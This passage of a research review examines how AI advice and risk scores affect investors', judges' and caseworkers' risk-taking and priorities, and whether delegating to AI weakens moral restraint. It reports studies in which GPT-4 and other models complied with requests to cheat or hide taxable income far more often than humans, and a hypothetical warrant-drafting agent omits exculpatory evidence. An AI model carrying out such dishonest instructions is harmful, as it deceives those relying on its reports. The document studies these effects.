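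### Why this is not yet a change in risk appetite

A standard formula in finance shows what the experiment leaves open. Under simplifying assumptions, an investor choosing between cash and one risky fund should put this share of the money in the fund:

share = m / (g × s²)

Here m is the return the investor expects from the fund beyond what cash pays, s is the fund's volatility, and g is the investor's dislike of risk. With m = 3%, s = 20% and g = 2.5, the share invested in the fund is 0.03 / (2.5 × 0.20²) = 30%. If advice persuades the investor that the fund will earn 4.5% more than cash, the share rises to 45%. It also rises to 45% if m stays at 3% and g falls to 1.67. Both changes lead to the same portfolio, but only the second is an increase in the investor's appetite for risk.

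The participants had good reason to change their beliefs. Past returns are a poor guide to future ones, and participants might reasonably have assumed that the AI knew more than they did about eleven unfamiliar products. Many people also misread their own portfolios, so their choices are weak evidence of how much risk they wanted. Asked after the task, 27% said that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%.

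The experiment included one rough test of risk appetite. After making their final choices, participants rated their general tolerance for risk from zero to ten. The four groups differed in which portfolio was recommended and whether it came with an explanation, but their average ratings all fell between 5.05 and 5.19. Choi and colleagues used these ratings to check that the groups were comparable and to adjust some of their estimates, not to measure an effect of the advice. Still, because participants gave the ratings after receiving the advice, a large effect of the aggressive portfolio on how they saw their own appetite should have shown up. One general question asked minutes later could easily miss a small effect, and a single recommendation is unlikely to change anyone's appetite much.

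A better test would bring the same people back weeks later and give them no advice. It would use new products, because people offered the original eleven might repeat their last answer. It would also include gambles with stated odds, such as an even chance of winning 25,000 won or losing 10,000, so that people would have little reason to hold different beliefs about what they were offered. If people who had received the aggressive portfolio still accepted more risk than the others, the advice would have changed people's appetite for risk. A third group that never received advice would show which of the two recommendations had caused the change. To learn about operators who use such a tool every day, the researchers would have to repeat the advice over months before taking it away.

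### Advice about real money

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on customers of a large German savings bank. The study analysed the decisions of 130 people, who each considered ten real personal loans, with 100 euros to invest per loan. Customers decided first alone and then again after advice, and a lottery determined whose decisions would pay out. The advice came from an AI system, a banker working with the AI, or a banker whose use of the AI was not disclosed.

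On four of the ten loans, the AI alone and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement made more difference for riskier loans. Customers' own risk ratings of the four loans also ended up closer to the adviser's when a banker took part, which suggests that advice works at least partly by changing beliefs about risk. No group made its second decision without advice, so the experiment measures how much customers relied on each adviser but can't show whether either adviser changed their appetite for risk.

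*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) followed French employees' savings accounts from 2016 to 2021, a period in which a robo-adviser became available. This software recommended investments and emailed investors when their portfolios strayed too far from their targets, but they could ignore its advice. Compared with people who started to sign up and then declined, those who signed up raised the share of their money in equities by 3%, against an average equity share of 22%, and their returns rose by about 2.6% a year.

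People chose for themselves whether to sign up, and those who did may already have wanted more risk. The robo-adviser also began by asking about risk aversion. An employee who had left everything in a cautious fund out of inertia might therefore have ended up with a portfolio that suited the appetite they had all along. And the service was still running, so the long follow-up can't show what investors would have done without it. (Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data.)

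The robo-adviser doesn't seem to have made people comfortable with risk, since investors were significantly less likely to follow its recommendations when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020. Rebalancing after a fall usually means buying more of what has just lost value, and many people evidently didn't want to.

### Optimistic forecasts

Advice can also increase risk-taking by making people too hopeful. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants first saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half could talk to their peers.

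In an experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then revised their forecasts after using ChatGPT or talking to peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more conservative and their forecasts improved. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers may have encouraged the overconfidence. The experiment covered only one company, and a sharper rise in Nvidia's price would have favored the optimists. It also had no group that reconsidered alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from ChatGPT and how much from the moderating effect of colleagues.

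A forecast is a belief, so these executives raised m in the formula above. An investor who did the same would buy more shares without wanting any more risk than before. An organisation could correct this by comparing forecasts with what happened, but that comparison would not undo a change in people's appetite for risk.

Advice may have less influence when a choice depends more on values than on facts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. The experiment used a newer model than the pension study, but it was about generosity, so it is only indirect evidence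 about risk.

### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

Even a tool that gives no advice about risk might change how much risk people take. Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel safer behave less carefully and so lose some of the safety they gained. In his influential paper *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously.

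A safeguard can lead people to act less cautiously even when their appetite for risk stays the same. Suppose a driver will accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to get home ten minutes sooner. Better brakes cut that chance to one in two million at the old speed. Because the driver still accepts the original risk, he speeds up until the chance is back to one in a million. The danger is greatest when people overestimate the protection. For example, a sergeant might send weaker cases forward because he assumes the software "would have caught" a mistake.

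Studies of cars give mixed results. In *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. Both groups had about as many accidents, and observers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering in free flow traffic*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) found that drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit when using adaptive cruise control and lane centering. However, drivers choose when to switch these systems on, and may do so on open roads where they would speed anyway.

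Other studies found little or no compensation. Sayer, Bogard and colleagues (2011), in a field test of crash warnings for the US Department of Transportation, lent cars to 108 people for 40 days and kept the warnings off for the first 12. Once the warnings were on, drivers did not make phone calls or do other distracting things more often, although they spent slightly more time following other vehicles closely. Cicchino (2017) found in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* that cars with both systems had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without them, a reduction that would not have occurred if drivers had fully compensated.

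The difference may be because drivers notice better brakes every day, while automatic emergency braking rarely intervenes. If so, an AI tool that people constantly see catching errors should encourage more risk-taking than one that works unnoticed. This is a guess based on cars, and it may not hold for warrants or investments. None of these studies tested how people drove after giving up a system they were used to, so they can't show whether any carelessness would have lasted.

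### Handing the decision to an AI with other preferences

When people delegate decisions to an AI system, the system's attitude to risk also matters, and they may misjudge it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make a series of economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. Two of the choices were gambles in which people decided how many tokens to stake.

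| Gamble | People's average stake | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens; 35% chance of getting back three times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| 200 tokens; 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |

People expected GPT-4o to choose much as they would, but it took less risk than people did on the first gamble and more on the second. The first gamble returns an average of 1.05 tokens for each token staked and the second returns 1.25, so GPT-4o may have responded more strongly to the difference in average returns.

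People also projected their own preferences onto the AI. For every 10 extra tokens a person staked, their prediction for the AI rose by about 4, even though the AI had no information about them and gave everyone the same answer. Frequent users of generative AI predicted its choices no more accurately than other participants. In a later experiment, participants projected their preferences onto other people to a similar degree, so this seems to be an ordinary human habit that extends to AI.

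Someone who delegated the second gamble expecting the AI to stake 97 tokens would have 123 at risk, over a quarter more than they meant to accept, even though their appetite for risk hadn't changed. Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, but He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when people would delegate too often.

In the model, the loss from a bad choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants. Suppose a safe default loses 1, and working out the right choice personally would take too much effort. The AI's choice is off by 2.1, but the user sees only half of this error, so they expect a loss of 1.05², or about 1.1, and stick with the default. With a better AI that is off by only 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.9, and delegates. The real loss is 1.9², or about 3.6, so the user ends up worse off with the better AI than when they kept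 the default and lost 1.

The figures for GPT-4o may not hold for later models, which could come closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think users' tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI is likely to last longer, because even a model that matches the average person will take too much risk for some users and too little for others. Users could reduce the problem by telling the AI, before they delegate, how much they are willing to lose. But someone who assumes the AI already shares their attitude to risk has little reason to mention it.

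## Do officials take on the priorities built into an algorithm?

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new crime or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty, job and family. Many American courts now give judges a score that estimates this risk but doesn't account for a lost job or for mercy. If judges start to give the risk more weight because it has a number, a tool meant to improve their predictions could also change their goals.

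A judge who detains more people after seeing risk scores may have changed priorities or only beliefs about the defendants. Comparing decisions made with and without the scores can't show which. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

### Better predictions or different priorities?

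The participants were 2,140 members of the public recruited online. About half considered simulated bail cases based on the records of real defendants. The others considered applications for government home improvement loans, where an official has to weigh the chance of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. In each setting, half of the participants saw a risk score, which gave a probability but no recommendation.

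Three quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions, and the rest estimated the risk that each defendant or applicant posed. Green and Chen gave these tasks to different people because asking someone to estimate a risk would itself draw attention to it. They assumed that the deciders perceived the same risks, on average, as estimators who had the same information. If the score improved predictions and did nothing else, participants should detain a defendant whom they see as a 30% risk equally often with and without it. Green and Chen's fitted results show otherwise:

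| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The score made participants more cautious about loans at every level of risk. It also lowered their average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they refused about as many applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). In a simulation, Green and Chen estimated that better predictions alone would have cut refusals to 14.9%, and that the change in how people weighed risk raised them back to 23.2%.

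In the bail cases, participants given the score became more lenient toward defendants they considered low-risk and harsher toward those they considered high-risk. In the simulation, this widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Detention fell for both groups, but by less for Black defendants, who had higher measured risk on average, so the gap could grow without anyone becoming more prejudiced.

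Participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves. When they afterwards divided 100 points among the goals a judge or loan officer should pursue, those who had seen scores gave no more points to preventing crime or getting loans repaid than those who had not.

The bail result doesn't seem to reflect a greater fear of danger. On the fitted curves, participants detained half of the defendants at a perceived risk of about 46% without the score and 45% with it, so their decision threshold barely moved, but they applied it more consistently. Danger may have crowded out other considerations, as Green and Chen believe, or the score may have made people's risk estimates more alike. Without a score, one participant might put a defendant's risk at 20% and another at 60%, and the average of 40% matches neither estimate. If the score draws the estimates together, the average will predict decisions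 better even if nobody weighs danger differently.

The loan curves do imply a lower threshold, of about 52% instead of 69%. In the terms of the threshold model, participants went from feeling that refusing a good borrower was 2.2 times as bad as refusing a defaulter was good to feeling that it was only 1.1 times as bad. (These figures are rough, because participants saw very few applicants as that risky.)

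But this holds only if the deciders perceived the same risks as the estimators. The estimators' 38.5% was far too high, since only about 15% of the borrowers in the sample had defaulted. People who have to name a figure may overshoot, while people who only have to say yes or no may think "probably fine" and have no inflated figure for the score to correct. The score would then lower the estimates but leave refusals roughly unchanged.

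Green and Chen reject the idea that estimators and deciders perceived risk differently. Among applicants whose estimated risk fell when participants saw the score, almost half were refused more often. Green and Chen find it implausible that the score pushed the two groups in opposite directions. But if the score hardly changed the deciders' overall view of risk, chance alone would raise refusals for about half of the applicants. The deciders didn't ignore the score, since their refusals tended to follow the changes in the estimates. Asking them for their own risk estimates after they had finished deciding would help settle the matter.

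The experiment is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a score can change how people weigh risk while they can see it. It can't show whether people's values drift over time, because participants spent about 19 minutes on it and none of them made decisions without scores after seeing them.

### What Virginia's judges did

Researchers who study working officials usually see what the officials decided but not how much risk they perceived, so the researchers can rarely separate beliefs from priorities the way Green and Chen tried to. But they can still see whether officials keep a priority that conflicts with the algorithm's score.

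In 2002 Virginia introduced risk scores statewide for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, aiming to keep the quarter of eligible offenders with the lowest scores out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff. Those above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

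People with nearly equal scores pose nearly equal danger, so the ticked box must have caused most of the difference in their sentences. Some judges may have taken it to mean that the two groups differed more than they did. The tick also brought the lighter sentence within Virginia's guidelines, which saved judges from writing the justification required for any sentence outside them. Both explanations could hold even if judges came to care no more about danger than before.

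Judges kept their own priority of leniency toward the young. Young people reoffend more, so being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to those under 23.

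Young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants after the scores were introduced. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed the recommendations fully, so the actual increase was a little over a quarter of what the tool would have produced. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". On this view, judges spared young defendants because they had aims other than minimizing risk, not because they mispredicted who would reoffend.

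Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in racial disparities statewide, although they couldn't rule out a moderate one. But among the judges who seemed to respond most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

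The scores also lost influence. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and later became hard to distinguish from zero. Judges may have paid attention to the scores while they were new and then found them unhelpful. That explanation is simpler than the alternative, which is that judges had absorbed the tool's way of ranking people and no longer needed the ticked box. If they had, they should have spared more of the low-risk defendants, but the share they spared fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

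### Bail hearings and child welfare

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison. The Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and the county combined these scores into a bail recommendation. Court staff gave judges the assessment in even-numbered cases and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Judges released people without requiring cash in 74.4% of cases with the assessment and 74.8% of those without it. There were hints that the assessment made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

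The recommendations in Dane County had a built-in priority, because recommending cash bail implies a view about how bad a new crime is compared with needless harshness. Imai and colleagues calculated that the recommendations may have been too severe unless one gives great weight to preventing new crimes. The judges evidently didn't adopt that priority every time they saw a recommendation.

The trial would have missed a change in the judges' own values, though. The assessment came with a random selection of cases, so judges handled cases both with and without it. If months of reading risk scores had made a judge more afraid of releasing people, that fear would also have affected the cases without scores, and the two groups of cases would still have looked alike. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare these decisions with those of judges who had never seen the scores, or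 with the same judges' decisions before the trial.

Transcripts show more of how officials reason about a score. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. They were supposed to look at it only after discussing the report and reaching a provisional decision.

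Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, which they could have used to choose a threshold, but they never discussed those predictions. They paid more attention to very high and very low scores. They welcomed scores that confirmed their decision and explained away most of those that didn't. In one case they declined to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already looked into them. Overall, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions.

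The score changed only two decisions. In both, caseworkers had planned not to open an investigation but took further action after seeing a score of 16 or 20. A randomised trial in the same county, which Eiermann and colleagues summarise, fits this pattern. Caseworkers with access to scores investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports but did not dismiss fewer of the low-risk ones.

A high score is evidence of risk, so investigating more families with high scores may be sensible. A high score also makes a missed case harder to defend. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". McLaughlin and Spiess's model of people who fear going against a recommendation would also predict more investigations of these families, even if people cared just as much as before about protecting children and leaving families alone.

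### Scores as justification

Officials may also decide whether to use a score based on what they already want to do. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts and spent 50 hours observing one of them. One judge admitted to citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Another set aside a high score for a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man despite his low score, because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

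Hearings usually opened with a statement that a statistically validated assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own reasons. Several feared seeing a released defendant in the news for hurting someone, while detaining someone who would have done no harm brought no similar publicity. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores when doing so was politically useful and otherwise ignored them.

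Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders fits this account well. A high score raised the maximum sentence the guidelines recommended, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. Yet after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for a lenient sentence, an explanation several judges suggested. They doubt that judges learned from the tool that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities. If they are right, the tool had a large effect on sentences because it let judges act on priorities they already had.

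Interviews can't rule out an influence that judges don't notice. Green and Chen's participants reported the same priorities whether or not they had seen scores. A judge who claims to use the score only when it seems right may be describing each decision accurately, even if the scores have changed what seems right to them. Judges also have more reason than most people to present themselves as independent.

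Some judges hardly use the tool they are given. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania about an instrument meant to help them find candidates for alternative sentences. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case where it had made a difference. Many judges didn't know where on the form to look. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but most supported using data in sentencing and just found this tool useless.

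This is weak evidence about whether scores change priorities, because Pennsylvania's judges never saw the scores. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed them, leaving a small box that suggested seeking "Additional Information" about low- or high-risk defendants. Pruss attributes the lack of interest mainly to that history, to poor training and to local habits about when to order background reports.

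### Why professionals might shift less

Green and Chen's participants had never set bail or approved a government loan, and had no usual threshold for doing so. They knew only seven facts about each person, so the score was a large part of their information. Dane County's judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes gave them further details. Douglas County's caseworkers spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and usually reached a view before they saw the score, whereas the lay participants saw it alongside the facts.

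The surrounding law, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's presence may do more than experience to limit the influence of risk scores on judges in court. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. That study couldn't separate beliefs from priorities either, but it shows that judges respond to scores when they read about imaginary defendants. Professionals also have a reason to shift that laypeople in online experiments lack, because some can lose an election for releasing the wrong person.

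Virginia's record is the most informative on goal drift because it covers more than a decade. If regular exposure to a measure gradually made officials adopt its goal, the scores should have gained influence over time. Instead, their influence declined. This evidence is indirect, since Stevenson and Doleac followed courts rather than individual judges' values, and some judges must have retired during the period. Still, it counts against the idea that seeing a score is enough to weaken a norm as long-established as leniency toward young people.

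That norm held while the tool was crude and judges could easily dismiss it. Douglas County's caseworkers often rejected a score because it left out the details of the current allegation, such as whether a drinking parent had been driving with the child. Eiermann and colleagues point out that newer AI tools could process written descriptions of allegations. Caseworkers would then lose one of their best reasons for trusting their own judgment over the score, and it is unclear how independent they would remain.

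New recruits may be more susceptible than the people in these studies. Several of Pruss's judges thought a risk tool would be more useful to younger colleagues than to them. A caseworker who has seen a score beside every report since starting the job has had less chance than a veteran to form a separate sense of when a family should be left alone, and in that respect is more like Green and Chen's participants. If such caseworkers came to treat a low score as the purpose of the job, the agency's priorities would change even though no individual's values had.

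## Does handing a task to AI weaken moral restraint?

Delegation means giving an AI system an instruction or goal and letting it act on one's behalf, so the person may never see the act itself. A caseworker who reads a risk score, by contrast, still decides what to do. Suppose the police sergeant uses an AI agent to draft warrant applications and tells it to get as many approved as it can. The agent leaves out that a witness hesitated over the photographs. The sergeant would have refused to leave that out personally, but never asked the agent to do it. Researchers have studied whether people use delegation to benefit from acts they would refuse to do themselves, mostly by giving them chances to lie for small sums of money.

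### How people get around their own standards

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002) that people usually refrain from wrongdoing because they expect to condemn themselves for it. He used the term moral disengagement for the ways they avoid this self-blame. They can find a worthy purpose for the act or give it a harmless name, as soldiers do when they call bombing "servicing the target". They can also shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, ignore the harm or blame the victim. People in authority can avoid asking what their subordinates do for them.

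Moral restraint can weaken without any change in values. Bandura argued that armies turn civilians into fighters by changing how recruits see killing, without changing their moral standards. Two people with the same standards can therefore behave very differently if only one of them has found an excuse for doing harm.

The engineer Mary Cummings applied a similar idea to software with the term "moral buffer", meaning an interface that lets an operator feel distant from, and less responsible for, the harm done. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she warned that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency, especially if users see the interface as a legitimate authority. She was writing mainly about weapons, where physical distance matters too, but a form on an office computer could also act as a buffer.

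Behavioural economists argue that lying damages a person's self-image, so people cheat more when they can avoid knowing or saying exactly what they are doing. One way to avoid it is to delegate the decision to someone likely to choose selfishly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) summarises an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone else to decide how much money to give away on their behalf. They tended to choose the delegates who would give least, and donations fell.

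All three accounts imply that people will cheat more through an AI system, but under different conditions. If people mainly want to avoid saying or knowing what they do, a vague instruction should increase cheating much more than an explicit order to lie, and showing people exactly what the machine will do should reduce it. If the machine acts as a buffer, cheating should rise even when people must spell out each lie. If Bandura is right about harmless names, the wording on the screen should affect how much people cheat.

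### Ten rolls of a die

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested delegation with a task used in hundreds of studies. Participants saw ten die rolls, reported each one, and earned the reported number in cents. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Someone who sees a 3 and reports a 6 knows the report is false, so the task measures restraint rather than skill at judging evidence. Cheating in this task predicts real behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

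In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple algorithm in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, and those in the delegation conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and the results below cover only those people. In the third, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent.

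| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter each number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | State what the machine should report for each of the six faces | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
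| Own words | Write instructions for a chatbot or a person | About 75% |

The first four rows were nearly the same in both studies. If delegation had merely attracted people who already meant to cheat, honesty should have been clearly lower when delegation was optional. The figure for written instructions is based on what participants said they had intended. Independent readers classed only about 60% of the instructions as honest.

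The 15% figure somewhat overstates the dial's effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the participants did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of those who used the dial cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

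The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised Köbis and colleagues, who had expected that spelling out a lie would feel about as bad as telling it. The drop would fit the idea that the machine acts as a moral buffer. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, compared delegation to "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability". But people who reported the rolls themselves had to lie each time, whereas those who wrote rules could decide on all their lies at once, and some people may find it easier to make one dishonest decision than ten, with or without a machine.

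### Why vague goals led to more cheating

Köbis and colleagues attribute the extra cheating among people who turned a dial toward profit to plausible deniability. Unlike people who wrote rules, they didn't have to state that a 2 should become a 6. Some participants also gave vague written instructions. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that lying seems to hurt people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else to lie.

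But the dial did not show what the algorithm would report at each setting, and it labeled cheating "profit". Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) varied these two features separately with 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Half of the participants could preview the algorithm's reports at every setting before choosing. Independently of whether they had the preview, half saw a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

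The preview made no significant difference to the settings people chose. On a dial from 1 (most honest) to 7 (most dishonest), people with the preview chose 4.28 on average, and those without it chose 4.09. The people who had the preview did use it, since they tried more settings and predicted more accurately what the algorithm would report.

Changing the label from "profit" to "cheating" lowered the average from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%, and the share who chose the honest one rose from 11% to 30%. People also rated a high setting as more morally acceptable when it was labeled "profit", although the algorithm did the same thing under both labels.

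This result fits Bandura's point about harmless names better than the idea that people need to stay ignorant. People chose a dishonest setting even after seeing exactly what it did, as long as nobody called it dishonest. They may still have deceived themselves to some extent, because the more dishonest the setting they chose, the more they underestimated what it would earn them. They predicted their earnings after choosing, so they may have been excusing themselves.

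The labels don't explain everything. Even when the dial was labelled "cheating", 70% of people asked for at least some, compared with about 25% of those who wrote explicit rules in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues. The two experiments recruited different people, but the gap is large. A dial makes it easy to compromise, and a fifth of Engelmann's participants chose the exact midpoint. It also lets people cheat without writing down a false number. A setting called "maximise approvals" might make it easier for the sergeant to leave out the witness's hesitation, even if the software displayed a detailed explanation of what the setting did.

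### Do people ask more of a machine than of a person?

Delegating to a human can also weaken restraint, so a fair test of AI's effect has to compare the two. Köbis and colleagues had participants write die-roll instructions for both a chatbot and a person, and found no significant difference in how much cheating the participants asked for.

They found a small difference in a tax experiment. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% "tax" that went to the Red Cross. Unlike cheating on the die rolls, hiding income took money from a charity most participants supported. The 695 people in the analysis intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and chatbots to declare 82.9%. Other people who read the instructions saw no difference in how dishonest the instructions were.

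When people had to put a request into words, it made little difference whether they were addressing a machine or a person. The large effects came from using training data or a dial to instruct the machine, and the experiments did not test either method with human assistants. People might cheat as much if they could instruct a human with a dial. But such controls are common in software, whereas a boss usually has to instruct an employee in words.

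Other research on machines and selfishness has had mixed results. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person. But in their own experiment, people were more generous toward their group when artificial agents acted for them. The experiment used a collective risk dilemma, in which a group must contribute enough in total to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to a machine therefore doesn't always make people more selfish, and the effect may depend on what delegating lets them commit to or conceal.

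### Who refuses a dishonest order?

The difference between humans and machines was much larger among the agents that received the instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave the same written requests to AI models and to recruited people, whom they paid a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, 26% of human agents and 61% of AI agents fully complied. AI models still complied with requests written for human agents, and many humans refused requests written for a machine, so the gap doesn't come from people phrasing requests differently for machines.

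In the tax results from the Köbis and colleagues working paper, human agents were no more likely than AI agents to refuse to cheat. Both were told to hide all the income, and 35% of each group reported it honestly instead. But 39% of the human agents hid only some of it, which AI agents almost never did. Many people evidently were willing to cheat, but less than they were told to.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often or less. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request reduced the models' obedience more than a general reminder about honesty did.

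A human assistant who is asked to do something dishonest might refuse. Out of 100 requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, humans would carry out about 42 and GPT-4 about 93, so replacing the humans with GPT-4 would more than double the number of dishonest acts even if the requests stayed the same. Similarly, a sergeant whose junior officers used to refuse to leave out evidence could appear less scrupulous than before, even if the sergeant's requests hadn't changed, because nobody refuses them any more.

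People may even seek out agents who won't refuse. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### When AI advises people to lie

Earlier experiments tested whether an AI system could persuade people to tell a lie themselves. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that a higher number could earn them more money. Most of them first read short advice for or against honesty, written either by other participants or by GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice.

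Honest reports would average 3.5. People who got no advice averaged 3.98, so some lied even without encouragement. The average rose to 4.59 after AI advice that encouraged lying and to 4.58 after similar human advice. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether it came from the AI (4.00) or a human (3.92). Knowing whether a human or an AI had written the advice also made no difference. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, 2021) described an earlier experiment with 1,572 people that also found AI advice as corrupting as human advice.

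In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) reran the analysis of the 2023 experiment on its original data and got the same main results, including when they made different statistical choices. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they didn't repeat the experiment with new participants.

The advice probably worked more by making lying seem acceptable than by giving people someone to blame. Participants rated how far the adviser was responsible for what they reported, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (fully), with 50 meaning equal shares. The average was only about 28, and much the same for AI and human advisers. People who put more responsibility on the adviser did not report higher numbers, but people who considered lying more justifiable or more common did. However, they answered these questions about lying after reporting, so some may have been excusing a lie they had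 already told.

### Does restraint return afterwards?

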